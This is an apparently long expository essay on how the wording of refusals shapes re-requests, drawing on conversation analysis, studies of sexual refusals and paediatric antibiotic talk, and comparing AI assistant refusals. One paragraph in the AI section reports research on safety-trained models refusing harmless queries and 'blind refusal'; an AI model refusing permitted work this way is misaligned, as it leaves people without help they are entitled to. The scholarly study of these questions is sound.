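# How the form of a refusal affects what people ask next, between people and with AI assistants

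## What a refusal consists of and why its form might matter

A refusal is a reply that turns down a request, an offer, an invitation or a suggestion. People refuse each other, and AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now refuse people too, often because a request looks harmful or breaks the rules of the company that runs the assistant. Refusals with the same outcome can take different forms. One person says "no" and stops, while another hesitates, apologises, explains and proposes something else. Researchers who study conversation have argued since the 1980s that this difference affects what happens next, because a hesitant or explained refusal gives the person who asked something to respond to.

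The *next turn* is what the refused person says or types immediately after the refusal. They may drop the matter, ask why, accept a substitute, or ask again. Asking again is a *re-request*, whether the person repeats the request, rewords it, asks for something smaller, or gives a better justification.

### Reading talk turn by turn

Much of the evidence on how people refuse comes from conversation analysis, a method that Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson developed from sociology in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Analysts record talk that would have happened anyway, such as phone calls and family meals, and transcribe it in detail, including breaths and silences timed to tenths of a second. They then work out what each turn does at that point in the conversation. Wallis (2023), in *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis*, explains the approach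 to computer scientists by comparing it to studying sparrows by examining a few varied specimens closely, where a statistician would draw a large random sample. The method is good for showing that a practice exists and how it works, but much less useful for measuring how common it is or establishing cause and effect.

To work out what a speaker meant, analysts normally look at how the other person responded rather than asking the speaker. *Next-turn proof procedure* (van Burgsteden, 2023) gives an example in which someone remarks that it is a beautiful day, adding "isn't it", and the other person answers that it's just gorgeous. The answer contains its own judgement, so the second speaker evidently took the remark as an invitation to share an opinion and not merely as a question to confirm. As van Burgsteden concedes, "proof" is too strong a word. A turn has a meaning even if nobody replies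 to it, and people sometimes dodge. In one rape trial, a defence lawyer put it to the witness that she had known the defendant was interested in her, and she replied only that he had asked how she had been.

Someone who asks again after a refusal may have taken it for a "maybe", or may have understood it and decided to push. The next turn often looks the same in both cases, so it is limited as evidence of how the person understood the refusal.

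A request and its answer form what conversation analysts call an *adjacency pair*, in which one speaker's action calls for a particular kind of response from another. Greetings, questions and invitations also work this way. When the response doesn't come, people notice and try to get it. Eilittä and Vatanen (2025), in *Adjacency pair*, describe a small boy who calls "daddy" three times, touching his father's neck before the last attempt, until the father says "what". People ordinarily repeat themselves when they get no answer, so a refusal so vague that it hardly counts as an answer might lead them to ask again for that reason alone. The pairs are somewhat looser in typed conversation, since other messages can come between a question and its reply.

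The *preferred response* is the one a turn is designed to receive, which for a request is a yes, and it is usually prompt and plain. The *dispreferred response*, here a no, usually comes late, softened and with an explanation. Pillet-Shore (2017) stresses in *Preference Organization* that preference in this sense concerns public conduct rather than private wishes, so a person who dreads a party but accepts the invitation at once has still given the preferred response. (A minority of analysts do tie the word to personal wishes, as Pillet-Shore notes in *Preference* (2023).) Either answer can also take the other's usual form. A yes after a long pause can sound reluctant, and a quick, unsoftened no can sound rude.

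### The parts of a spoken refusal

Suppose Dana asks a neighbour, Sam, for a lift to the airport on Saturday, and Sam turns her down in the usual way. The table lists the parts of Sam's answer in the order Dana hears them.

| Part | Sam's answer | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Half a second of silence, then a breath | Warns Dana that a plain yes may not be coming |
| Preface | "Well," | Puts off the refusal a little longer |
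| Mitigation | "I'd love to, but" | Softens the refusal |
| Refusal marker | "I don't think I can." | Does the refusing, here with a hedge inside it |
| Account | "My car's at the garage until Monday." | Gives the reason |
| Alternative offer | "I could book you a taxi." | Proposes something else instead |

Not every refusal has all six parts, and the last is optional even among polite people. A *bare refusal* is one without an account.

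Real refusals look much like Sam's. In one of the field's most frequently analysed phone calls, a woman invites another over for coffee that morning. The second woman takes a breath, laughs, says "Well" and remarks on how sweet the invitation is. She then says that she doesn't think she can make it, because she is running an advertisement in the paper and has to stay near the phone. Pillet-Shore observes that "I don't think" makes the refusal sound uncertain although it is not open to negotiation. The woman's reason is also typical. People mostly say that they can't accept, and seldom that they don't want to, so that nobody is at fault.

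Hesitation can lead a requester to give up before hearing a no. Pillet-Shore (2023), in *Dispreferred*, describes a call in which a young woman, Madge, asks a friend's mother whether she can rent the bottom part of her garage. The mother starts with "Well", checks that Madge means to live there, then begins a sentence with "It's just" and lets it trail off. After almost a second of silence, Madge finishes it for her with "Not possible". The mother agrees and explains that her own daughter had tried it and they could not get the garage closed. Delay gives the requester time to improve the request or withdraw it gracefully.

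Counts from larger collections support most of this picture. *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* (Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues, 2023) used film of everyday life among speakers of eight languages on five continents, and identified over a thousand moments when one person sought another's immediate help, for instance to pass a knife. People complied about seven times as often as they rejected the request. Of 90 rejections, 57 gave only a reason, 10 combined "no" with a reason, and 6 were just "no"; in the other 17 people did something different, such as turning away or telling the asker to get it themselves. A plain "no" was rare in all eight languages. Earlier work by the same team had linked unexplained rejections to friction between the two people. These were tiny favours among family and friends, so the proportions may not hold for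 strangers or for serious requests.

The textbook claim that rejections come later than acceptances has held up less well. Kendrick and Torreira (2015), in *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, measured 195 responses to requests, invitations and similar turns in recorded phone calls, 72 of them rejections. As expected, "well" began 29% of the rejections and only 5% of the acceptances. But the most common gap before the first word was about a quarter of a second for both, and the share of rejections rose only among responses that took longer than roughly 0.7 seconds. Delay was more closely related to how the answer was worded than to whether it was yes or no. Hedged acceptances came late, while the 18 flat rejections, which had an explicit "no" and no softening, came early, a third of them before the other speaker had finished.

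A delay can also signal a refusal in writing, where pauses can last much longer. In *Dispreferred responses when texting*, a study of 329 text-message exchanges, replies to a request or invitation that took more than a minute were much more likely to be a no. But Stokoe and colleagues (2019) found, in calls involving mediators, police negotiators, emergency services and salespeople, that once someone has already resisted, a delay may be a sign that the person is coming round.

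The usual explanation for why people soften refusals is *face*, which Goffman (1967) defined in *Interaction Ritual* as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" in an encounter. A refusal can damage the requester's face, and people are expected to protect each other's face as well as their own.

The parts that protect Dana's feelings may also help her to ask again. Sam's hesitation gives her time to make the request easier to grant. "I'd love to" suggests that Sam is willing and that only circumstances stand in the way. According to CARLA, a language-teaching research centre at the University of Minnesota, delay may also imply that the refuser would agree if it were possible. Sam's reason for refusing, that the car is at the garage, gives Dana an *obstacle* she may be able to remove by saying "You could take mine." If Sam had said only "No, sorry", she would have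 had nothing in particular to fix. The conversation analyst Judy Davidson used the term *subsequent version* for a request, offer, invitation or proposal that a speaker remakes in this way after an actual or likely rejection.

But an explanation can just as easily stop someone from asking again. If Dana has no car either, she learns from Sam's explanation that asking again is pointless, and she may go straight to the taxi. After a bare "no", she would have wondered whether Sam was busy or annoyed, or had not realised how early the flight was, and she might well have asked why. So it is unclear whether explained refusals produce more re-requests overall. Much depends on whether the requester can do anything about the reason and whether she believes it.

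### From neighbours to assistants

To carry the argument over to AI assistants takes three claims, and any one of them could be false while the others are true:

1. The form of a refusal changes what people do next.
2. Assistant refusals have the forms in question, and training put them there.
3. Users respond to those forms as people respond to each other.

It is harder to show that the form of a refusal changes behaviour than the airport example suggests, because people choose the form to suit the situation. Sam may hedge because Sam is half willing. If Dana then asks again and gets her lift, the hedge may not be the cause, since Sam may have hedged and Dana may have asked again because the answer was still open. Recordings alone rarely settle this. An experiment that keeps the decision the same and varies only the wording is a better test.

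Anyone with enough refusals can count how often assistants use these forms. A chatbot's pause usually reflects computing time and tells the user little about the answer, so delay has to appear in the text instead. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the refusals of sixteen AI models were mostly explicit and morally judgemental. They use the term "explanatory preface" for material about the specific request that comes before the first refusal marker. Such a preface is about the closest typed text comes to Sam's "Well", but the user reads a finished message and cannot step in halfway as Madge did. The part of the claim about training needs separate evidence, because a language model learns from enormous amounts of human writing and could have picked up apologies and excuses there without any company setting out to teach them.

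The comparison between users and ordinary conversation partners is the weakest of the three. Some of the closest evidence comes from the reverse case, in which people refuse machines. *Rejecting a robot's offer* (Tisserand and Baldauf-Quilliatre, 2024) analysed 95 occasions on which visitors to a university library rejected help from Pepper, a humanoid robot, and found that the way they refused showed whether they were applying human norms to the robot. *Rejecting unsolicited offers in human-robot interaction* (Mortensen, 2025) studied a robot that offered people water on a university campus and tried to persuade those who declined. They rarely gave in, but they explained their refusal, often using a glass or bottle they already had. People seem to give reasons for refusing even to a machine when it presses them.

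Older evidence comes from Wallis, who studied transcripts of people booking travel by phone with automated systems and looked for the points where they swore. He assumes that callers swear at a machine to punish it, as they might punish a person, when it behaves oddly and doesn't explain why. If so, an unexplained refusal from a chatbot should irritate users much as one from a neighbour would. But he discusses only two conversations in detail, and users who are irritated or swear don't necessarily ask again.

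People may also respond differently to a chatbot's refusal than to a person's. If Dana asks Sam twice, she risks seeming pushy to someone she will see again on Monday. Asking a chatbot again takes a few seconds, and the user can start a new conversation that doesn't include the refusal. Users might therefore ask again often, however the refusal is worded. Li and colleagues suggest that the reason given in a model's refusal may affect whether users change their behaviour, lose trust or simply rephrase, but they analysed the models' replies and did not observe users.

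A re-request can be reasonable, because models refuse some things by mistake. A programmer who asks how to kill a process, meaning how to stop a running program, might set off a refusal meant for questions about violence, and could sensibly reply by explaining the term. Li and colleagues cite research in which safety-trained models often refused harmless queries, and other work on "blind refusal", where a model declines to help someone get round a rule no matter how unjust or absurd the rule is. In cases like these, asking again gives the model a chance to correct its mistake. But when someone has asked for help in hurting another person, a second attempt with a new justification puts pressure on a refusal that ought to stand. A count of re-requests includes both kinds, so if a new refusal wording halved the count, it might have discouraged people with harmful aims or turned away people who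 had a good reason and were never invited to give it.

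## Recorded invitations and offers: what speakers do after a hesitant answer

The idea that a likely refusal prompts a second try goes back to Davidson's *Subsequent versions of invitations, offers, requests, and proposals* (1984). Davidson studied what speakers do when an invitation, offer or request gets silence or only weak agreement. The speaker can take either response as the start of a refusal, and may change the invitation before the other person has said no.

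Suppose Dana asks Sam, "Could you drive me to the airport on Saturday?" An answer is due, but Sam says nothing. Dana can tell that something may be wrong, but not what it is. She guesses that Sam doesn't want to get up early and adds, "It's not till the afternoon." This gives Sam another chance to answer. Sam can say "Oh, the afternoon's fine" and accept the new version without having turned down the old one.

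A weak "yeah" can set off the same process, but it sounds weak because of how the person says it, since many wholehearted acceptances are only one word long. In one of the phone calls that Kendrick and Torreira analysed for their timing study, Margy wants Emma's help with some bookkeeping. Emma isn't free and proposes to come over after her soup and salad. After a second of silence, Margy says "Well", pauses again, and then says "Okay" in a low, flat voice. Emma asks whether the work has to be done now, though she could have treated the matter as settled. Kendrick and Torreira count Margy's answer as an acceptance because she said okay, but Emma evidently heard it as less than full agreement.

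### Pressing on or letting someone off

Speakers sometimes respond to a silence by making a refusal unnecessary, rather than by trying to make a yes more likely. In another call, Emma tells Nancy that she would like to have her over. Nancy answers, "You're a real sweetheart," which is warm but doesn't accept the invitation. After 0.7 seconds of silence, Emma says she wishes Nancy had a car so that she could come. Emma has supplied the obstacle herself, so Nancy no longer has to refuse or explain.

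Conversation analysts have cited a similar exchange since the 1970s. One person asks whether a place has a good cook, waits 1.7 seconds, and then says, "Nothing special?" The other person says "No" and explains that everybody takes turns. The original question favored a yes, but the new wording lets the other person agree by saying no.

Dana could also have filled Sam's silence with "Don't worry if you're busy." Davidson's term "subsequent version" covers remade requests, whether the change presses for a yes or makes a no easier. A count of subsequent versions would therefore overstate how often people push for a yes, unless it separated the two kinds.

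### Before a refusal and after one

An invited person who hasn't explicitly refused can still accept a changed invitation without going back on their word. Once they have refused, accepting means changing their mind, and an inviter who tries again is disputing their answer. The inviter may also have more information by then, because people often give a reason when they refuse. A new version of the invitation is a re-request only if it comes after the refusal.

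The two can be very hard to tell apart. *The Negotiation of Future Actions and Interpersonal Relations* (Reichl, 2022) discusses an example from Emanuel Schegloff in which Ava suggests that Bee come to her school and see the new place. After half a second of silence, Bee says "Yeah, maybe" and then starts to say "nah". Before she finishes the word, Ava adds that Bee can come into a class with her. Bee, talking at the same time, says she hasn't thought about that lately and laughs. Ava tries again, asking why Bee doesn't, since she wouldn't have to do anything. Bee then wonders aloud whether someone called Donna went back to school.

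Ava let the silence pass and changed the invitation only after Bee had also said "maybe" and started to say no, so it's hard to say whether she was trying to prevent a refusal or responding to one. Her last attempt is clearly a re-request. Bee's account gave her no practical obstacle to remove, and Ava replied to a worry about effort that Bee hadn't mentioned. People can evidently ask again even when they've been given no reason they can address. Ava's attempt failed, and Bee changed the subject.

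Schegloff treats both of Ava's attempts as reworkings of the invitation. Reichl objects that they are different actions, and "why don't you" does seem to question Bee's answer as well as improve the offer. The distinction affects counts of re-requests, because a person can challenge a refusal without repeating the request.

Reichl sets out Schegloff's list of what a requester can do after a refusal. They may accept it with a word or two, query it as if they had misheard, or reject it, for instance by criticising it. They may also repeat the request, change it or add an inducement. The other person can refuse each new attempt, so an exchange can run to many rounds.

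Alternative offers, by contrast, give the requester something new to answer. In another of Kendrick and Torreira's calls, Mark suggests that Joanne call him on Saturday morning, and she says that she'll probably call him on Thursday. Reichl calls such a reply a *counter*. It turns down one plan and proposes another, which the original speaker usually then has to accept or refuse. Mark could still insist on Saturday, but he would have to turn down Thursday.

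Good manners sometimes require a quick no to an offer. Schegloff's example is an offer of the last piece of pie. In one of the recorded calls, Leslie offers Joy some frozen fruit to repay a favour, and Joy begins her "for goodness sake, no" before Leslie has finished. Kendrick and Torreira suggest that accepting could have made Joy's favour look selfish. A person who repeats an offer like this may also be doing so out of politeness, so the repetition is poor evidence that the first no sounded weak.

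Nobody seems to know how often people persist after a refusal. Reichl and Kapogianni, in *A delicate balance*, point out that little research follows the conversation beyond the first request and the first refusal. They searched recordings of informal talk in Britain and Ireland for refusal exchanges that contained irony, and found 17. Because the exchanges were selected for irony, they can't be used to estimate how common second attempts are. They do include disputes over plans that never turned into quarrels, and in 10 of the 17 exchanges Reichl and Kapogianni saw no sign of bad feeling between the speakers.

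### How long a silence has to be

In Kendrick and Torreira's timings from 185 phone calls, people about to refuse mostly started on time but put off the refusal with breaths and opening words. How well a silence predicts the answer therefore depends on whether it is measured to the first sound or to the first word after any "well" or "um". In the call in which a woman turns down an invitation to coffee, her first sound comes about 0.15 seconds after the invitation, but the first word after her breath and her "Well" comes at about 0.77 seconds, so her answer is prompt by the first measure and late by the second. Across the calls, the most common timing for rejections was slightly earlier than for acceptances when measured to the first sound, because people often breathe in before a rejection and can do so while the other person is still talking. When measured to the first word after any "well"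 or "um", it was about 0.3 seconds later.

To compare types of answer, Kendrick and Torreira measured the time until the first word of each answer, counting "well" and "um" as words. The table shows their percentages as numbers of answers.

| Type of answer | Up to about 0.7 seconds | After about 0.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain acceptance | 85 | 2 |
| Hedged or grudging acceptance | 27 | 9 |
| Softened or indirect rejection | 37 | 17 |
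| Flat rejection | 17 | 1 |
| All answers | 166 | 29 |

Of the 29 late answers, 18 (62%) were rejections, compared with about a third of the earlier answers, so a no was more likely after a long silence. But a speaker who took a long silence for a no would have been wrong almost four times in ten, and three-quarters of the rejections came sooner. Kendrick and Torreira write that very late responses are rejections "with very few exceptions", which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

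All but three of the late answers were hedged, softened or indirect. Roughly three-quarters of the answers that began within 0.3 seconds were plainly worded, whether they were yes or no, compared with only 15% of those that took longer than 0.6 seconds. Kendrick and Torreira judged whether an acceptance was hedged without considering its timing or whether it began with "well", so this pattern doesn't result from how they defined their categories.

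The first word of an answer also predicted the decision better than the silence before it did. Answers that began with "well" were rejections 78% of the time, and those that began with "um" were rejections 67% of the time. Answers that began with neither word nor a breath were rejections 21% of the time.

Short gaps are weaker evidence still. Schegloff had illustrated delayed rejections with silences of only 0.3 seconds, including one before a woman turned down a lift to the beauty parlour. Kendrick and Torreira found that gaps of this length were no more typical of rejections than of acceptances. (The silences in older transcripts may have been longer than they look. Gail Jefferson's timings, which were available for most of the calls, ran shorter than the computer's, so that a printed 0.3 seconds was really closer to half a second.)

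Earlier support for the textbook claim came partly from averages. Stivers and colleagues (2009) studied yes-or-no questions and found an average gap of about 0.08 seconds before a yes and 0.4 seconds before a no. Kendrick and Torreira object that a few very long silences can raise an average even when the typical yes and the typical no come equally fast. Questions that only seek information may also work differently from invitations. *Revisiting Preference Organization in Context* (2020) examines such questions because timing studies had produced results that didn't fit analysts' understanding of preference.

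Kendrick and Torreira's study has a limitation that bears directly on Davidson's claim. To get a clean measurement, they left out 33 exchanges in which the first speaker paused and then added something, or the other person asked a question before answering. In one of these, Gordon asks a friend about driving in, hears nothing for half a second, and adds "Or not." Half a second later the friend says no, but gives a time for being downtown anyway. The silence after Gordon's question is the kind Davidson wrote about, because it led Gordon to revise the question. The remaining data include only silences in which the first speaker waited and the other person eventually answered, so they can't show how long people usually wait before speaking again, or how many of the interrupted silences would have ended in a no.

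Experiments on listeners avoid part of this problem, because the experimenter sets the length of the gap. Kendrick and Torreira describe one by Roberts and Francis (2013), who played people scripted requests, each accepted after a gap of 0.2 to 1.2 seconds. The listeners rated how willing the second speaker was. Their ratings didn't differ reliably for gaps of up to 0.7 seconds, then dropped between 0.7 and 0.8 seconds. The listeners were therefore hearing reluctance in acceptances, which fits the phone calls, where most late acceptances were hedged.

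*The significance of silence* describes a related experiment that recorded electrical activity in the brain while people listened to short dialogues from real speech. The researchers looked for the N400, a brain response that tends to be larger when a word is unexpected. When the answer came after 0.3 seconds, "no" produced a larger N400 than "yes". When it came after a full second, the difference was gone, apparently because listeners no longer expected a yes more than a no.

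### When someone has already resisted

A silence can mean something different once a person has turned a proposal down. *When delayed responses are productive* (Stokoe and colleagues, 2020) describes cases from mediation, sales talk and conversations with suicidal people in which someone who had resisted a proposal gave a cooperative answer after a delay.

They explain the delay by its effect on face. If a caller has told a mediator that mediation would be pointless, agreeing at once to the mediator's next suggestion looks like giving in. A pause separates the answer from the plan the caller dismissed, so the caller can agree to what looks more like a new proposal. A delay can therefore help someone who has refused to agree without embarrassment, just as it lets Sam refuse Dana gently.

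Waiting is sometimes the better response to a hesitation. A mediator who hears a pause as more resistance and quickly proposes something else may interrupt a caller who was about to agree. The caller then has a new proposal to consider, which may be worse from the mediator's point of view.

The researchers set out to study delayed responses that moved the conversation forward, so their collection shows that such responses exist and what they achieve, but not how often silence after resistance ends in agreement. Many of these silences may end in a second refusal. The persuaders also had a professional reason to continue after the first refusal, which a friend offering a spare theatre ticket may not have.

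In spoken conversation, a pause of more than about 0.7 seconds is a fairly good sign that a quick, plain yes isn't coming. It is a much poorer sign of a refusal, and after earlier resistance it may even come before agreement. How long a reply can take before it counts as late also depends on the medium, and in Rendle Short's (2015) texting study it was a minute. Davidson's work shows that people remake offers when an answer is slow or weak, but none of these studies compares how often they ask again after a hesitant refusal and after a prompt one. A speaker who changes an offer during a silence hasn't necessarily ignored a no, since the other person may not have given one yet.

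## Refusing sex: are indirect refusals misunderstood?

When someone refuses without using the word "no", the person who asked can say later that they didn't realise it was a refusal. This matters far more for sex than for a coffee invitation, because a man accused of rape may say that the woman never made herself clear. According to the *misunderstanding account*, which critics trace to the linguist Deborah Tannen's work on miscommunication between the sexes, many such men are telling the truth, because women refuse indirectly and men miss it, and clearer refusals would prevent much unwanted sex. *Just Say No?* (Kitzinger and Frith, 1999) made the strongest case against blaming persistence on indirect refusals.

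### Teaching women to say no

Kitzinger and Frith criticised courses in date-rape prevention and assertiveness that taught young women to refuse with a plain, unapologetic "no". Some recommended the "cracked record" technique of repeating the word over and over. One handbook told readers to leave out excuses and justifications. Another guide warned that a man could take "Not now, can't we wait?" to mean that the woman needed a little more urging.

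The courses assumed that women who refuse indirectly lack a skill. To examine this, Kitzinger and Frith held focus groups with 58 female school and university students. The women seldom said they felt able to give a clear, direct "no", and they gave even fewer examples of having done so. One described talking for hours to men she wanted to get away from because she couldn't tell them she wasn't interested. Another wished for a button that would vaporise the man. Kitzinger and Frith gave no percentages because the same woman might call refusing easy at one point and difficult at another.

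The women nevertheless knew a lot about how people refuse. They expected to seem arrogant or feel foolish if they turned a man down flatly. They suggested softening the refusal with a compliment, such as "it's very flattering of you to ask", and saying they couldn't have sex, rather than that they didn't want to, because they were ill, had their period or had nowhere to go. They offered these as excuses a man would accept, not as their real reasons. Many recommended saying "not ready yet", which implies that they would say yes later.

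Conversation analysts had already found the same features in refusals of coffee and dinner. Kitzinger and Frith concluded that young women find it hard to "just say no" to sex partly because people rarely refuse anything with a plain no.

### From ordinary refusals to sexual ones

Kitzinger and Frith argue that people regularly refuse without saying "no", and that listeners regularly treat these answers as refusals. They cite Wootton (1981), who studied over 100 exchanges recorded in the homes of four-year-olds in Aberdeen and found that many of the parents' refusals did not contain the word "no".

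They also use one of Davidson's recordings, in which a speaker offers to show someone what a computer can do and perhaps teach them some programming. The other person waits 0.6 seconds, then says "Well I don't know if I'd wanna get all that involved" and laughs. The first speaker answers, "It's really interesting." This attempt to persuade makes sense only if the speaker has recognised a refusal.

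Men hear refusals like this every day and use them themselves, so Kitzinger and Frith find it implausible that men stop understanding them when the subject is sex. They think a man who presses on after "maybe later" has usually understood the refusal but doesn't like it, and that his claim to have misunderstood is a self-interested excuse. Changing how women talk would not solve that problem.

Kitzinger and Frith also warn that the courses could do harm. If a proper refusal needs a firm "no", then a woman who hesitated, paid a compliment or gave an excuse hasn't properly refused, and a man can say so in his defence. Even saying "no" may not be enough. In surveys they cite, about 40% of American female undergraduates reported having said no to sex when they fully intended to have it. In response, some courses taught women to back up a genuine "no" with a firm tone, eye contact or leaving the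 room, which gives people a reason to doubt any "no" that comes without them.

### How well the argument stands up

The focus groups can't show what men understand, because the women talked about refusing and nobody recorded an actual sexual refusal or what the man did next. Kitzinger and Frith knew of no research that had. They inferred men's understanding from recordings of other kinds of talk, and they acknowledge in a footnote that conversation analysts don't claim to read people's intentions from their words. Recordings can show that listeners treat hesitant answers as refusals, but they can't show whether a particular man is lying when he says he misunderstood.

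In 1999, Kitzinger and Frith treated a pause of 0.2 seconds as a sign of refusal, but Kendrick and Torreira's later timings don't support this. Their argument is stronger for answers that contain an excuse or an "I like you, but", because these give the listener far more information than a short silence does.

A small study supports the claim that people seldom refuse with a plain "no". In *Just Say, "Um . . . I'm Sorry. I Really Don't Have Time!"*, Hartnett and Fiedler (2010) asked 80 people at a Canadian university to fill out a brief survey. They coded each of the 42 refusals on the spot, using Kitzinger and Frith's four categories and adding one for an assertive "no". One of the four, "palliative", covers mitigation as well as alternative offers and postponed acceptances.

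| Part of the refusal | Refusals containing it, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Delay of 0.4 seconds or more | 7 |
| Preface, such as "well" or "um" | 8 |
| Palliative, such as "sorry" | 30 |
| Account, including a mere "I can't" | 29 |
| Assertive "no" | 9 |

Almost four in five people refused without an assertive "no". Only nine people gave elaborate refusals, using more than two of the parts. Eight of the nine were refusing Hartnett, who is blind, and one was refusing Fiedler, so people seem to have adapted the form of their refusal to the person asking. Hartnett and Fiedler judged delays by ear, so they may have missed some, and they didn't code what happened after the refusal.

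In *'You couldn't say "No", Could you?'*, O'Byrne, Rapley and Hansen (2006) point out that Kitzinger and Frith could argue, but not demonstrate, that men recognise indirect refusals of sex. O'Byrne and colleagues held two focus groups with young men and concluded that the men could recognise refusals without the word "no", as well as very subtle non-verbal ones. This evidence is useful, but it comes from men talking about refusals. They may have wanted to seem perceptive, and may have described cues that they would miss or ignore on a date.

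In *If a girl doesn't say no …*, the same three researchers (O'Byrne, Hansen and Rapley, 2008) looked at how young Australian men explain rape. They found that the men relied on the idea that rapists don't know the woman is unwilling, which the researchers argue serves to excuse the rapist. If young men can describe indirect refusals in detail, that excuse is harder to believe, at least as a general explanation.

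The main evidence for misunderstanding comes from Michael Motley, a communication researcher at the University of California, Davis. In a study described in Medical Xpress' *Why College Men May Hear 'Yes' When Women Mean 'No'* (2008), he used 16 messages that women give when they want to stop, ranging from "Let's stop this" to "I'm seeing someone else". Thirty women chose what they had meant when they used a message. Thirty men chose what they thought a woman had meant by it, and another 30 chose what they would mean by it. The men understood the direct messages, but they were as likely to take "Let's be friends" to mean "keep going" as "stop". Few men would have meant "stop" by any of the indirect messages. Motley thinks the misunderstanding happens because men interpret a woman's words by imagining why they themselves would say them.

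The questionnaire made misreadings likely. Only one of the four meanings listed for each message was "stop", so a man who answered at random would have missed it three times in four. The even split on "Let's be friends" is better than chance, but still poor. The questionnaire also gave each phrase without the pause, tone of voice or movement that might have made it clear. And because Motley's research left out men who understand a "no" and ignore it, it can't show how much persistence is due to misunderstanding.

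But Motley's examples do expose a gap in the argument from ordinary conversation. When someone responds to a spoken invitation with "It's getting late", the remark is clearly an answer. Sexual advances often come without words, so there may be no question for the same remark to answer. In *Dating Couples' Disagreements Over the Desired Level of Sexual Intimacy* (Byers and Lewis, 1988), 39 of the 56 disagreements began with no spoken request from the man.

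Byers and Lewis also provide some of the few figures on what men did next. They had 121 Canadian students keep records of their dates for four weeks, and 56 of them, 31 women and 25 men, described a disagreement in which the man wanted to go further than the woman. In 21 cases the woman said an unqualified "no", and in 17 she implied that another time or place might be acceptable. In most of the others she didn't refuse verbally, though she often moved away or blocked the man's hand.

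After the refusal, 34 men stopped without question and nine stopped and asked why or when. Four stopped but tried to persuade the woman, three stopped and showed displeasure or anger, and six continued the unwanted advances. About 17% of the students reported that the man tried again later on the same date, and the counts of immediate responses leave out these later attempts.

Men reported complying more when the woman's refusal was vaguer, with a correlation of −0.57 between how definite her words were and how far the man complied. This is the opposite of what we would expect if soft wording encouraged men to persist, and it is more surprising because men who had pressed on had a motive to describe the refusal as vague. Byers and Lewis suggest that most of the couples had done the disputed activity before, so the man could easily accept "another time" as an answer. The men's certainty that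 the woman was unwilling was unrelated to how definite she had been or to whether they complied, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that men persist because they are unsure.

These correlations rest on only 25 men. In the women's reports, more definite physical refusals were associated with greater compliance, but verbal refusals showed no such pattern. Quinn, Sanchez-Hucles and colleagues (1991), in *Men's Compliance With a Woman's Resistance to Unwanted Sexual Advances*, gave 45 couples imagined dating situations. The best predictors of the man's reaction were how intimate the situation was and how involved the couple were, though the researchers had expected the woman's type of "no" to affect it.

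### Recognising a refusal and still discounting it

Kitzinger and Frith did not test their warning, but it now has some experimental support. Upadhyay, Lavis and Proeve (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Affirmative Sexual Consent Cues*, randomly assigned students in Australia to read one of three versions of a story in which a woman makes sexual advances to a man. He either gives no clear cues, refuses indirectly by avoiding her eyes and trying to keep his clothes on, or refuses directly by pushing her away and shaking his head. Readers rated the encounter as almost equally non-consensual after either kind of refusal, with average consent scores of 26.5 and 26.6, compared with 35.0 when he gave no clear cues. But they blamed him more when he refused indirectly, with a blame score of 25.8, compared with 22.0 when he refused directly.

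The readers evidently recognised that the man was refusing, but still held his indirectness against him. Most of them were women, and all were outsiders reading a story, so the result is weak evidence of what the woman making the advances would have understood.

Jurors may make a similar judgement. In *Although Her Words Said No, Her Actions Spoke Otherwise* (Gillies-Goldsmith, Beres and Zajac, 2025), 50 American adults gave verdicts in fictional rape cases. In one, a woman refuses sex because she is too tired and drunk, and sex takes place later that night. In the other, the woman responds to repeated advances with indirect remarks that sex is unlikely. Thirty-seven participants chose not guilty. Of these, 32 agreed that the woman had not consented but thought the man reasonably believed she had. They tended to think a woman can imply consent but has to state a refusal. No participant read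 a version in which the woman said a firm "no" throughout, so the study can't show whether that would have changed their verdicts.

### Unclear refusals and negotiable ones

A man might think Katie's reason for refusing had lapsed a few hours later, so he could ask again without having misunderstood her. Gillies-Goldsmith and colleagues note that the women in Kitzinger and Frith's groups found temporary refusals easier to give, but that these led to more discomfort when the reason no longer applied and the man asked again.

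The speaker who said "It's really interesting" about the computer had also understood the refusal, and tried to change the other person's mind anyway. Kitzinger and Frith use the example to show that the refusal was clear, but it also shows that people may keep trying after a clear refusal. Their argument suggests that misunderstanding is not usually why people persist. It leaves open whether the wording affects persistence by including a reason that someone who has understood the refusal can try to argue away. Some men persist whether or not they are given a reason. *Exploring Definitions and Prevalence of Verbal Sexual Coercion* describes men who continue after a refusal because they think "working a yes out" of an unwilling partner is acceptable.

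A refusal is *unclear* if the person who asked can't tell whether the answer is no. It is *negotiable* if they can tell, but the wording suggests that something could change the answer. "Yeah, maybe" after a long silence is unclear. Sam's "My car's at the garage until Monday" is clear, because Dana knows Sam won't be driving her as things stand, but negotiable, because she could lend Sam her car. *Negotiable* describes what the wording makes possible, not what the refuser wants. If a woman refuses sex by saying she has a headache, her partner could offer an aspirin, but she isn't asking for one.

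If Sam's answer is unclear, Dana may ask "Is that a no?" or start arranging when to meet. If it is clear but negotiable, she is more likely to ask when the car will be ready or offer her own. Adding "no" would make Sam's answer clear, but "No, my car's at the garage until Monday" would still give Dana a reason to offer hers.

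## Doctors who decline to prescribe antibiotics: how the wording affects parents' resistance

Recordings of invitations and offers rarely come with counts of what people did after different kinds of refusal, but research on antibiotics provides some. Parents take children to the doctor with coughs, sore throats and earache. Most of these infections are viral, so antibiotics can't cure them, and unnecessary prescriptions help drug-resistant bacteria spread. Doctors therefore refuse the same treatment many times in similar circumstances, which lets researchers compare how they do it.

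*Non-antibiotic treatment recommendations* (Stivers, 2005) draws on 570 video-recorded visits to American paediatricians and focuses on the 309 in which the doctor did not recommend antibiotics. In 252 of these, the doctor first recommended doing something, such as giving the child cough medicine or plenty of liquids. In 29, the doctor began by ruling a treatment out, as in "She doesn't need any antibiotics." In the other 28, the doctor recommended nothing or the wording fitted neither type. Stivers concluded that parents were more likely to resist when the doctor began by ruling a treatment out.

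Parents resist *actively* when they question or challenge a recommendation, and *passively* when they hold back from accepting it, for instance by staying silent. Stivers and Tate (2022) explain in *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes* that silence counts because doctors expect parents to say "okay" to a treatment plan, though not to a diagnosis. If parents don't say it, doctors justify the plan, ask whether it sounds all right, or change it.

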